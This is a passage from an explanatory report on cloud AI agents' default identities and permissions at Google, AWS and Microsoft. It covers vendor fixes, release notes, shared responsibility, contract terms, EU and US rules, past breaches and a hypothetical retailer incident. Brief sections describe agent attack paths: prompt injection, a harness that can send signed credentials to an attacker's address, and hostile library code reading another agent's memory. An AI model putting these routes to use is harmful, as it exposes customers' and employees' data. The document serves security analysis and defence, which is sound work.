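Google also left its defaults in place when it replied to researchers. It told XM Cyber that both services were "working as intended". By January 15, 2026, when Shparaga and Hasson published their findings, Google had forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. Google revised its documentation after Unit 42's separate study of the shared service agent. ServiceNow responded similarly to AppOmni, calling the behavior intended and explaining it better.

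The researchers objected to what Google's roles allowed and to how few customers would expect it. A response of "working as intended" can be accurate without addressing either objection.

### A default that changed within eight days

Google changed a default much faster with CodeMender, a command-line tool whose agent finds and fixes security flaws in code. It runs on the developer's own computer, where its builds and tests could change or delete files. On August 4, 2026, Google added a sandbox that restricts these commands but left it off by default "to allow seamless dependency resolution". The sandbox could interfere when a build needs to fetch other software. On August 12, Google turned the sandbox on by default to protect developers' machines.

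The new default did cause some trouble, which Google Cloud recorded in later release notes:

- On August 27, it fixed an error that could stop the sandbox from starting.
- In September, it fixed permission errors that occurred when processes in the sandbox tried to create log files.
- In October, it fixed a fault that had kept sandboxed sessions from recording the agent's tool calls in the audit log.

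The audit log fault was one unexpected drawback of the safer setting, which for a time left developers with a worse record of what the agent had done.

Google also made it less risky to turn the sandbox off. In October, it replaced an option that removed several protections at once with separate options. A developer whose build fails in the sandbox can now turn it off and keep the checks on which commands the agent may run. Since November, the tool has warned developers when commands run outside the sandbox.

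CodeMender's default was easier to change than Agent Runtime's. CodeMender had entered public preview only on July 21, so few people depended on the old behavior. A developer is also normally at the keyboard when a command fails, whereas an agent that answers customers at night might fail for hours before anyone notices. And changing a sandbox setting, unlike changing an identity, doesn't require anyone to grant new roles. Still, Google accepted some broken builds in exchange for a safer default, and fixed the problems as they appeared.

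### New agents and old ones

Changing a default only for new agents avoids most breakage but leaves existing agents on the old setting. In June, Google turned on tracing, a step-by-step record of what an agent does, for newly deployed agents built with its Agent Development Kit. The retailer's new agents would be easier to investigate than its older ones, even though the older ones may have broader access and fewer people may remember how they work.

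As with generated roles, a fix to generated code doesn't automatically reach copies that customers already have. In July, Google fixed a flaw in the web applications generated by its Agent Studio. The flaw could let an attacker make an application's server send requests to destinations the attacker chose. The fix applied only to newly generated applications. Anyone who had generated one before July 1 had to regenerate and redeploy it, so customers who missed the notice kept the flawed code.

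Role manager, an AWS account setting, creates roles automatically. AWS says it reuses an existing role if that role already matches the required permissions. If an old, broad role counted as a match, some new resources would still get it even after AWS narrowed its template.

Microsoft has gone furthest in changing existing agents. Customers previously had to recreate older Copilot Studio agents to give them Entra agent identities. According to a Microsoft notice recorded in Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, on August 24, 2026, Microsoft began letting customers start the conversion themselves. In September, it began converting the remaining agents automatically.

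If a customer does nothing, this change puts older agents in the same directory as newer ones, where administrators can find and disable them. It doesn't necessarily reduce what the agents can access, because some also use a person's credentials.

A conversion could also stop an agent from working. If the retailer had a Conditional Access rule blocking all unapproved agent identities, it might block a newly converted agent. Microsoft recommends starting such rules in report-only mode, which would reveal the problem before it affected anyone.

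ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) describes AWS's newest response, an additional option called AWS IAM for Agents, which the company announced at its conference in December. It gives each agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity and its own credentials. That would help distinguish agents from one another, but an agent with its own identity can still have a role that is too broad, as the toolkit's roles showed.

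### How customers learn of changes

Release notes are the most obvious source for changes to defaults. Google lets customers filter its notes in the console or query them as a database, but the labels don't reliably show which changes will affect an existing agent. Google filed CodeMender's new sandbox default, the tracing default and a new default model for agents' memories under "Feature", so a customer who read only the entries labeled "Breaking" or "Change" would have missed all three.

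**Managed policies** are written and maintained by AWS for its customers. AWS keeps numbered versions, so an administrator can compare the current text with an earlier one. AWS's edits apply automatically to existing roles, which can correct a role's permissions but can also give it more access, as happened with AgentCore's token role in November. A policy that a customer copied into its own account doesn't change when AWS edits the original.

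Microsoft posts notices for tenant administrators in its message center. It labeled the notice about Copilot Studio conversions "Stay informed", although the change affected existing agents. An administrator who opened only notices that required action could have missed it.

**Independent trackers** compare successive versions of a vendor's documentation and can catch unannounced edits. For example, Entra Diff recorded that Microsoft clarified that Conditional Access rules aimed at agent identities don't cover agents acting on behalf of a user. A company relying on such a rule to stop its delegated agents would need to know this. Most entries record minor edits, such as corrected spelling or a renamed placeholder in sample code.

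A documentation edit also doesn't prove that the product changed. On its page about inheritable permissions, Microsoft had left a note questioning whether developers could list individual permissions or choose only "all allowed" and "none". Entra Diff recorded the note's removal but said this wasn't evidence of a product change. Microsoft's own writers seem to have been unsure, which helps explain why its guides disagreed on that point.

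Customers can reduce this uncertainty by testing the default themselves. Every month, the retailer could deploy a harmless agent without an identity setting, then look up its effective identity and that identity's roles. The test takes a few minutes and would reveal a change that Google hadn't announced. It wouldn't explain the change or give advance notice, so the retailer would still need to read the release notes.

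### The case for permissive defaults

Vendors want a customer's first deployment to work. AWS gives this reason for role manager's broad templates, which let customers build without "granting access to each service" themselves. A beginner who gets a permission error may not know which of several accounts needs the permission, as a developer on Google's forum found.

A strict default could lead to broader access. An administrator who keeps running into permission errors might give the agent an editing role over the whole project, which would be less safe than a ready-made role with moderate permissions.

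AWS answers the security objection by advising customers to refine the roles as their workloads mature. Each role records the template it came from, so customers can find every role that role manager created. Some customers also get a free 90-day analysis of unused access when they first turn role manager off.

This is reasonable for a test account with invented data, where an attacker would gain little, but less so when the prototype gradually becomes the real system. The retailer's developers might connect their test agent to the live orders table because a manager liked the demonstration, and nothing requires anyone to review the role when they do. AWS provides good tools for narrowing the role's permissions, but somebody has to decide that the workload is now "mature".

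The argument is even weaker for Google's shared identity. An agent with its own identity starts with enough access for a simple first deployment, and the retailer's order agent would need an extra grant for its BigQuery table under either identity. The shared identity's broader default mainly helps agents whose data is in storage buckets.

Backward compatibility is a better reason for Google to be cautious about changing existing agents. Some customers probably have working agents that read files through the service agent, and removing that permission without warning would break them. Google could still make agent identity the default for new agents and leave the old ones alone, as Microsoft did in Foundry.

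Safer options can have drawbacks. Microsoft now requires an eligible license for Conditional Access for agents. It has also introduced a preview of a "default inactivity policy" for agent identities, which an administrator must enable. The policy warns an agent's owner after 60 days without activity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. This would remove forgotten prototypes, but it would also disable an agent used only once a year, such as for an annual stock count.

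### How many customers keep a default

The choice among the four responses depends heavily on how many customers act without being forced to. Google doesn't give this number on its setup page or in its release notes.

An invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose a platform has 1,000 agents on a broad default, and customers will deploy another 500 in the next year. Let *a* be the share of agents whose owners switch to a safer setting on their own, and *b* the share whose owners would restore broad access if the vendor took it away. The number of agents with broad access after a year is then:

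> default unchanged: 1,500(1 − *a*)
>
> changed for new agents: 1,000(1 − *a*) + 500*b*
>
> changed for all agents: 1,500*b*

If *b* is 10%, the results are:

| Vendor's response | 20% of owners act | 80% of owners act |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the default or add a safer option | 1,200 | 300 |
| Change the default for new agents | 850 | 250 |
| Change existing agents too | 150 | 150 |

If only 20% of owners act, changing every agent leaves 1,050 fewer agents with broad access than a warning does. If 80% act, the difference is 150, and the vendor might reasonably decide that this doesn't justify breaking working agents. More owners may also act if the warning comes with a safer option, especially if they only have to change one setting.

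Two indirect signs suggest that many owners don't act, though neither measures how many agents still run on a default. Microsoft began converting Copilot Studio agents automatically within weeks of letting customers do it themselves, so it evidently didn't plan to rely on customers to convert them. Customers also have more identities to review than before. In a 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, 76% of organisations reported sharp growth in machine and other non-human identities, according to ITPro.

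Vendors are well placed to estimate how many agents a stricter default would break. Google's platform records an effective identity for every agent, so Google could count how many use the shared service agent and how many of those have ever read a stored file. The second count would be a rough estimate of the number that would break.

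## Who is responsible for the access an agent inherits

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the *shared responsibility model*. The provider secures the machines and software it runs, and the customer secures what it puts on them. This works well for the locks on a data centre or an employee's weak password, but less well when the provider creates an identity and chooses its permissions over the customer's data.

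### What each side has to secure

AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the company's usual formula, in which AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" the cloud. AWS also publishes a more detailed list of responsibilities for hosted agents, and Google Cloud publishes a shorter one for its agent platform. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* covers AI services in general and divides them into the AI platform, the application built on it, and how people use it.

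| | Provider's work | Customer's work |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Hardware, isolation between microVMs, operating system patches | Agent code, permissions, prompt injection, matching sessions to users |
| Google | Infrastructure and the platform, including access controls | Access controls for the customer's own data and services, application security, monitoring |
| Microsoft | Hosting the model, computing infrastructure, built-in safety controls | Data, identities and access, configuration, prompt injection, user training |

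The division of responsibility depends partly on how the customer deploys an agent. AWS patches the language runtime for agents deployed as plain code, but customers who use containers have to rebuild their own images. Customers who run agents on machines in their own AWS account take on more of the work. According to Microsoft, however, the customer remains responsible for identities and access whichever kind of service it buys.

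AWS and Microsoft make the customer responsible for prompt injection. David C doubts anyone will fully fix that flaw, so it matters who set the permissions a fooled agent can use.

Customers can also be responsible for the behavior of code that the provider wrote. According to *Security and access controls*, AWS maintains a ready-made agent program, called the harness, that passes on some model settings without checking them. A caller who can change those settings could send a signed request, including session credentials, to an address of their choice. AWS leaves filtering the settings to customers who don't fully trust their callers.

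SoftwareOne (2026), a Microsoft reseller, describes a similar division of responsibility for Agent 365, Microsoft's product for managing agents. Microsoft supplies the monitoring and controls, while the customer decides what agents may do and "owns the outcomes". SoftwareOne calls this division reasonable but advises customers not to treat it as settled.

### An identity that belongs to neither list

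According to Google's page, Google manages access controls for its platform, and the customer manages them for its own data. The default service agent involves both, since it is Google's account and can read the customer's files, but the page doesn't mention the service agent.

If the furniture retailer treats the service agent as its own responsibility, it has to manage an account that is hard to find in the project's settings and whose role it can't edit. If it learns of the problem, it can switch its agents to another identity or override the role with a deny policy.

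Responsibility for a generated role on AWS is easier to assign, because the role belongs to the customer's account and the customer can edit it. But the customer may never have read it. If a developer deploys a harness without naming a role, AWS's command-line tool creates one and adds permissions for the features the developer turned on. AWS separately warns that policies created by this tool "grant broad access" and aren't suitable for production, so it expects the customer to replace them.

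In older Microsoft Foundry projects, unpublished agents share an identity that Microsoft created. An administrator at the customer assigned that identity's roles, so the customer chose the permissions but didn't choose to have all the agents share them.

### Contract terms for agents' actions

Google's contract is more explicit about responsibility than its security guidance. A mid-2026 version of Google Cloud's Service Specific Terms makes the customer "solely responsible" for its agents' actions. The customer is also responsible for authorising the agents' access to data and systems, judging whether they suit the task, and supervising them in production.

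This wording doesn't settle who authorised the default service agent's access. Google could argue that the retailer did so by deploying an agent without choosing another identity. The retailer could reply that it never authorised access to payroll, and that Google granted the role automatically. The retailer's account is closer to what happened, but a court might give more weight to Google's published description of the role.

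Google Cloud records that it added terms for agentic services on April 8, 2025. Its setup page from that July still listed no alternative to the shared identity. If the terms already had their present wording, customers were solely responsible for authorising access while the setup instructions didn't cover how to avoid the default.

Google also excludes agents' actions from its definition of "Generated Output". It promises to defend customers against some claims that generated output infringes intellectual property, but because of this exclusion, the promise appears not to cover agents' actions. The exclusion doesn't affect a payroll leak, because the promise never covered privacy claims.

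Google extended its acceptable use rules to agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a contract tracker that uses a language model to write its summaries. The tracker also reports that a customer's duty to cover Google's losses from certain third-party claims now includes breaches involving agents.

The general part of AWS's Service Terms, in the version of May 11, 2026, makes customers responsible for ensuring that their use of AI services complies with the law (AWS, 2026). For AgentCore Payments, a preview feature added to the terms that month, ConductAtlas reports stricter wording that makes developers solely responsible for security safeguards and any resulting disputes.

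Both companies offer less protection for features in preview:

| | Google | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None |
| Most the provider will pay | $25,000, or the contract's usual limit if that is lower | What the customer paid for the feature in the previous 12 months |
| Advice about data | Don't process personal data unless Google states otherwise | Don't process sensitive data unless AWS states otherwise |

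This affects customers who try to limit inherited access, because some of the controls are themselves in preview. Google began recommending its agent identity while that feature was still in preview, and Agent Gateway remained in preview later in the year. By default, Google's data processing terms don't apply to preview features either. A retailer that wanted the gateway to protect payroll would have to check whether Google had made an exception. In May, Google clarified that using a preview component doesn't cancel Google's unrelated commitments for the rest of a service.

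These contracts divide responsibility only between the provider and the customer. An employee whose salary data leaks never agreed to them, and they don't bind regulators.

### Duties under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The retailer is the controller for its payroll files, and its cloud provider is normally a processor. The Cyber Resilience Act, a newer EU law, applies to manufacturers.

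| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 25 | Controllers | By default, use only the personal data needed for each purpose |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors | Security measures appropriate to the risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Manufacturers of hardware and software products | A secure configuration by default |

Article 25 also covers who can access data. An order agent that can open payroll files is hard to reconcile with it, even if the agent never opens them. The duty falls on the retailer, although the default came from Google. In guidelines adopted in 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, expects controllers to assess off-the-shelf software and switch off functions that have no legal basis. The GDPR only encourages the companies that make the software to take data protection into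 account.

Article 32 of the GDPR could apply to the provider. In March 2025, the UK's data protection regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million for security failings, its first fine on a processor under the UK's version of the GDPR. Advanced had failed to fully protect its own systems with multi-factor authentication, so the case doesn't establish that a processor breaks the law by offering a broad default that customers can replace.

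People harmed by a breach can claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR. If both companies are responsible for the damage, either may have to pay the full compensation and then recover a share from the other. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the GDPR places on processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. A claim against Google over the service agent would probably depend on Article 32.

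The Cyber Resilience Act deals with defaults more directly, but most of its duties aren't yet in force. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026, and the requirement for secure defaults applies from December 11, 2027. The law covers products with digital elements, and it covers a cloud service only if a product needs that service to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer developed the service or had it developed. A standalone agent platform would therefore usually fall outside it. The EU's NIS2 directive requires large cloud providers to manage security risks, but has no equally direct rule about the default settings they offer customers.

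A deployment tool that developers download is a closer case. AWS's starter toolkit could arguably count as a product, and the role it generates could count as part of its default configuration. AWS could answer that the toolkit is free software, or that the role exists in the cloud and isn't part of the product.

The act could also bind a platform's customer. Suppose the retailer sells an adjustable desk under its own brand, and the desk's app relies on a hosted agent that the retailer built. The retailer would be the manufacturer under the act, and the agent could count as part of the product. From December 2027, the retailer might have to ensure that the agent's default access is secure, even if it had accepted that default from a cloud provider.

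### American guidance

The two main American agencies that advise on this subject differ in whose responsibility they emphasise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in its 2011 guidelines on public cloud computing that an organisation can't delegate accountability for security to a cloud provider. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its international partners put more of the burden on vendors. In *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), they ask software makers to take ownership of their customers' security outcomes and to ship products that are secure without extra work.

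Vendors often publish a hardening guide, which lists what customers must change to make a product safe. In its guidance, CISA prefers a "loosening guide", which starts from a safe product and explains the risk of relaxing each setting. By these definitions, AWS's advice to replace generated policies before production is a hardening guide, and so is Google's recommendation to choose agent identity. An agent identity that starts with little access and must be granted anything more is much closer to what CISA wants.

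The agencies' positions are compatible, because a vendor can owe its customers a safe default while the customers remain accountable for their data. Neither document creates a general legal duty for private companies.

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It asked for comments on how existing standards, including OAuth, could be used to identify agents, limit their access and record what they do. The paper only proposes a project, so customers can't yet use it to judge whether a platform's defaults are acceptable.

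### The Capital One and Drift breaches

In March 2019, an attacker accessed data that Capital One, an American bank, kept on AWS. The attacker sent requests through a misconfigured firewall to the metadata service, which returned temporary credentials for the firewall's role. The role could list and read the bank's storage buckets, which is far more access than a firewall would normally need. The breach affected about 106 million people in the United States and Canada.

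In August 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. It faulted the bank for moving important systems to the cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and for not correcting the problems in time. The bank later agreed to pay $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits. The regulator didn't fine AWS, but a bank supervisor ordinarily couldn't, so the penalty is little evidence of whether AWS shared the blame.

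AWS attributed the breach to the bank's firewall and permissions. But in November 2019 it introduced the version of the metadata service that requires a session token, which makes this kind of theft harder. Customers could keep using the old version, and Zenity's test showed that AgentCore, which AWS launched in 2025, still allowed it at first. Both times, AWS improved how machines hand out credentials well before anyone could assume that the roles attached to those credentials had narrow permissions.

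The Capital One breach is a good precedent for roles that customers write themselves, but a weaker one for shared identities whose roles customers can't edit, because the bank could have removed the firewall's access to storage with one change to its own policy.

Salesloft, a sales software company, hosted Drift, an AI chat agent for companies' websites. Customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce and other services. In August 2025, attackers used access tokens for these connections, stolen from Salesloft, to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat researchers estimated that the campaign affected more than 700 organisations.

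Salesloft held the tokens, so the customers couldn't have guarded them better. But each customer had approved the connection, and the attackers could take only what that customer's token allowed. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, told its own customers that it was responsible for the tools it chose. Salesloft and Salesforce stopped the access by cancelling the tokens for everyone, which no single customer could have done.

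The Drift breach shows that a provider's failure can expose many customers' inherited access at once. It doesn't show who should be responsible for broad default permissions, because the attackers started by breaching the provider.

### Which side is better placed to act

A provider knows what its default permissions allow, can change them for every customer, and can test a narrower role before releasing it. AWS's sample role for the harness limits access to memories whose names begin with that harness's name, so a customer can start with a narrower memory permission without designing it.

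The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 5,000 customers use a broad default, and each would need two hours to review and replace it. The provider could change the default with 2,000 hours of work, but this would break some customers' agents, at a cost of ten hours each. If *b* is the share of customers affected, the costs in hours are:

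> customers fix it themselves: 5,000 × 2 = 10,000
>
> provider changes the default: 2,000 + 5,000 × *b* × 10

If the change breaks agents at 5% of customers, the provider's fix takes 4,500 hours, less than half the time the first option takes. At 16%, the two options take the same time. The comparison also favors the first option, because it assumes that all 5,000 customers act.

The customer knows things about an agent's access that the provider can't. Google can see that an agent reads a storage bucket, but not whether the bucket holds product photographs or salaries, or whether the agent is supposed to read it. To decide this, a provider would have to inspect its customers' data, which most customers would reject. The customer also chooses the agent's tools and decides when a prototype is ready for real work.

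Customers make poor choices when they have full control. AWS warns that developers who run agents on their own machines often give them administrator credentials or production roles. A hosted platform's safe default wouldn't prevent that, and an administrator can later widen a narrow role.

These arguments support making the provider responsible for the access an agent has by default, and the customer responsible for any access the customer adds. A warning moves some responsibility to the customer, but how much should depend on whether the customer was likely to see it and could easily act on it. A recommendation on the setup page is better than a note in a list of roles, and a prompt that makes the developer choose an identity is better than either.

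### One incident under three identities

Suppose the retailer runs an order agent and a payroll agent. Employees tell the payroll agent about debts, pay disputes and sick leave, and the platform keeps these conversations in the agent's memory. A developer adds a software library to the order agent without knowing it contains hostile code. The code gets the order agent's credentials, uses them to read the payroll agent's memory and sends 600 employees' conversations to an attacker.

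The retailer was responsible for checking the library, whichever platform it used. The order agent could have had access to the payroll agent's memory for three different reasons:

- **Default:** the retailer left the identity setting blank on Google's platform, so both agents ran as the shared service agent, whose role covers every memory in the project.
- **Generated:** AWS's toolkit, in its late 2025 version, created a separate role for each agent, but each role covered every memory in the account. The hostile code found the memory's identifier in the payroll agent's image.
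- **Custom:** the retailer wrote a narrow role on AWS. An administrator later widened it to all memories, and to the images, to get rid of an error.

| | Default | Generated | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the permissions | Google | AWS, through its toolkit | The retailer |
| Could the retailer edit the role? | No, but it could use another identity | Yes | Yes |
| Who could have narrowed it for other customers too | Google | AWS, for roles not yet generated | Nobody |
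| Who answers for the agent's permissions under the provider's published division | Unclear for this identity | The retailer | The retailer |
| Who has duties under GDPR Article 25 | The retailer | The retailer | The retailer |
| Who should answer for the excess access | Mostly Google | AWS and the retailer | The retailer |

The last row is a judgment about fairness, and a court might well disagree. Under the default, nobody at the retailer chose to let the order agent read the payroll agent's memory, and nobody there could remove that permission from the role. Google's recommendation of a safer identity counts against the retailer, more so if it deployed the agents after the recommendation appeared. It counts less if the agents were older and nobody had a reason to reread the setup page.

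Responsibility for the generated role is the hardest to judge. AWS wrote the policy, but its documentation warned customers not to rely on it in production. The retailer owned the role and could read it, but put it into production anyway. AWS's template would be the larger part of the problem if the agents were a week-old test that accidentally received real data, but the retailer's neglect would matter more if they had served employees for a year without a review.

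AWS had no part in the mistake with the custom role. It might still help prevent similar mistakes, for example by showing administrators what else a wildcard would expose, but AWS doesn't make a customer's mistake by offering a permission system that allows it.

The retailer would have to deal with its employees and the data protection regulator in every case. It might recover some of its losses from the provider afterwards, but the contract terms make that difficult, even when the provider chose the default.

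### Accountability inside the customer

Even when the customer is plainly responsible, it may be unclear which person has to act. The developer who deployed the order agent may know nothing about payroll. The administrator who granted a role may have left. The payroll manager knows why the data is sensitive but may never have heard of the order agent.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID lets customers record a *sponsor* for each agent identity, a person or group who is accountable for the agent and can be contacted in a security incident, for example. An *owner* has technical control, which sponsors lacked in Compass's tests. Separating the roles is sensible because the person accountable for an agent's purpose doesn't need to be able to impersonate it.

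But a sponsor may be accountable for access they can't see. Suppose each of the retailer's 30 showroom managers sponsors one agent. An administrator grants a permission to the blueprint principal, and all 30 agents inherit it. A manager who looked up their agent in the admin center wouldn't see the new permission, because the agent's entry omits inherited permissions. It would be better to ask the administrator who granted it or the blueprint's owner, though possibly neither is listed as the agent's sponsor.

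A group can also be a sponsor. The agent then still has a contact when one person leaves, but in a group of 40, everyone may assume that somebody else will respond. The retailer could name one member who has to answer first.

The difficulty is greater with Google's default identity because every grant affects all the agents that share the account. The retailer could record a responsible person for each agent, but someone also has to be responsible for the shared account, which includes refusing a grant that would help only one agent.

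AWS offers customers a scale for rating how well they manage agents' identities. At the lowest level, agents and people share some roles, permissions are broad, and there is no schedule for reviewing them. At the next level, each agent has its own role, and logs record its activity separately from people's. A retailer using the toolkit's roles would be partly at each level, because each agent would have its own role but every role would have overly broad permissions.

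For each agent, the retailer could record who needs it, who can change its identity, and who approved its access to each data store. The payroll manager would then have to approve the order agent's access to salaries, and would presumably refuse. But nobody requests inherited access, so no request would prompt the payroll manager to decide. The retailer would have to work out each agent's effective access before the agent goes into production, and again whenever a shared role or template changes. It would then have to send the payroll manager any result that includes payroll.
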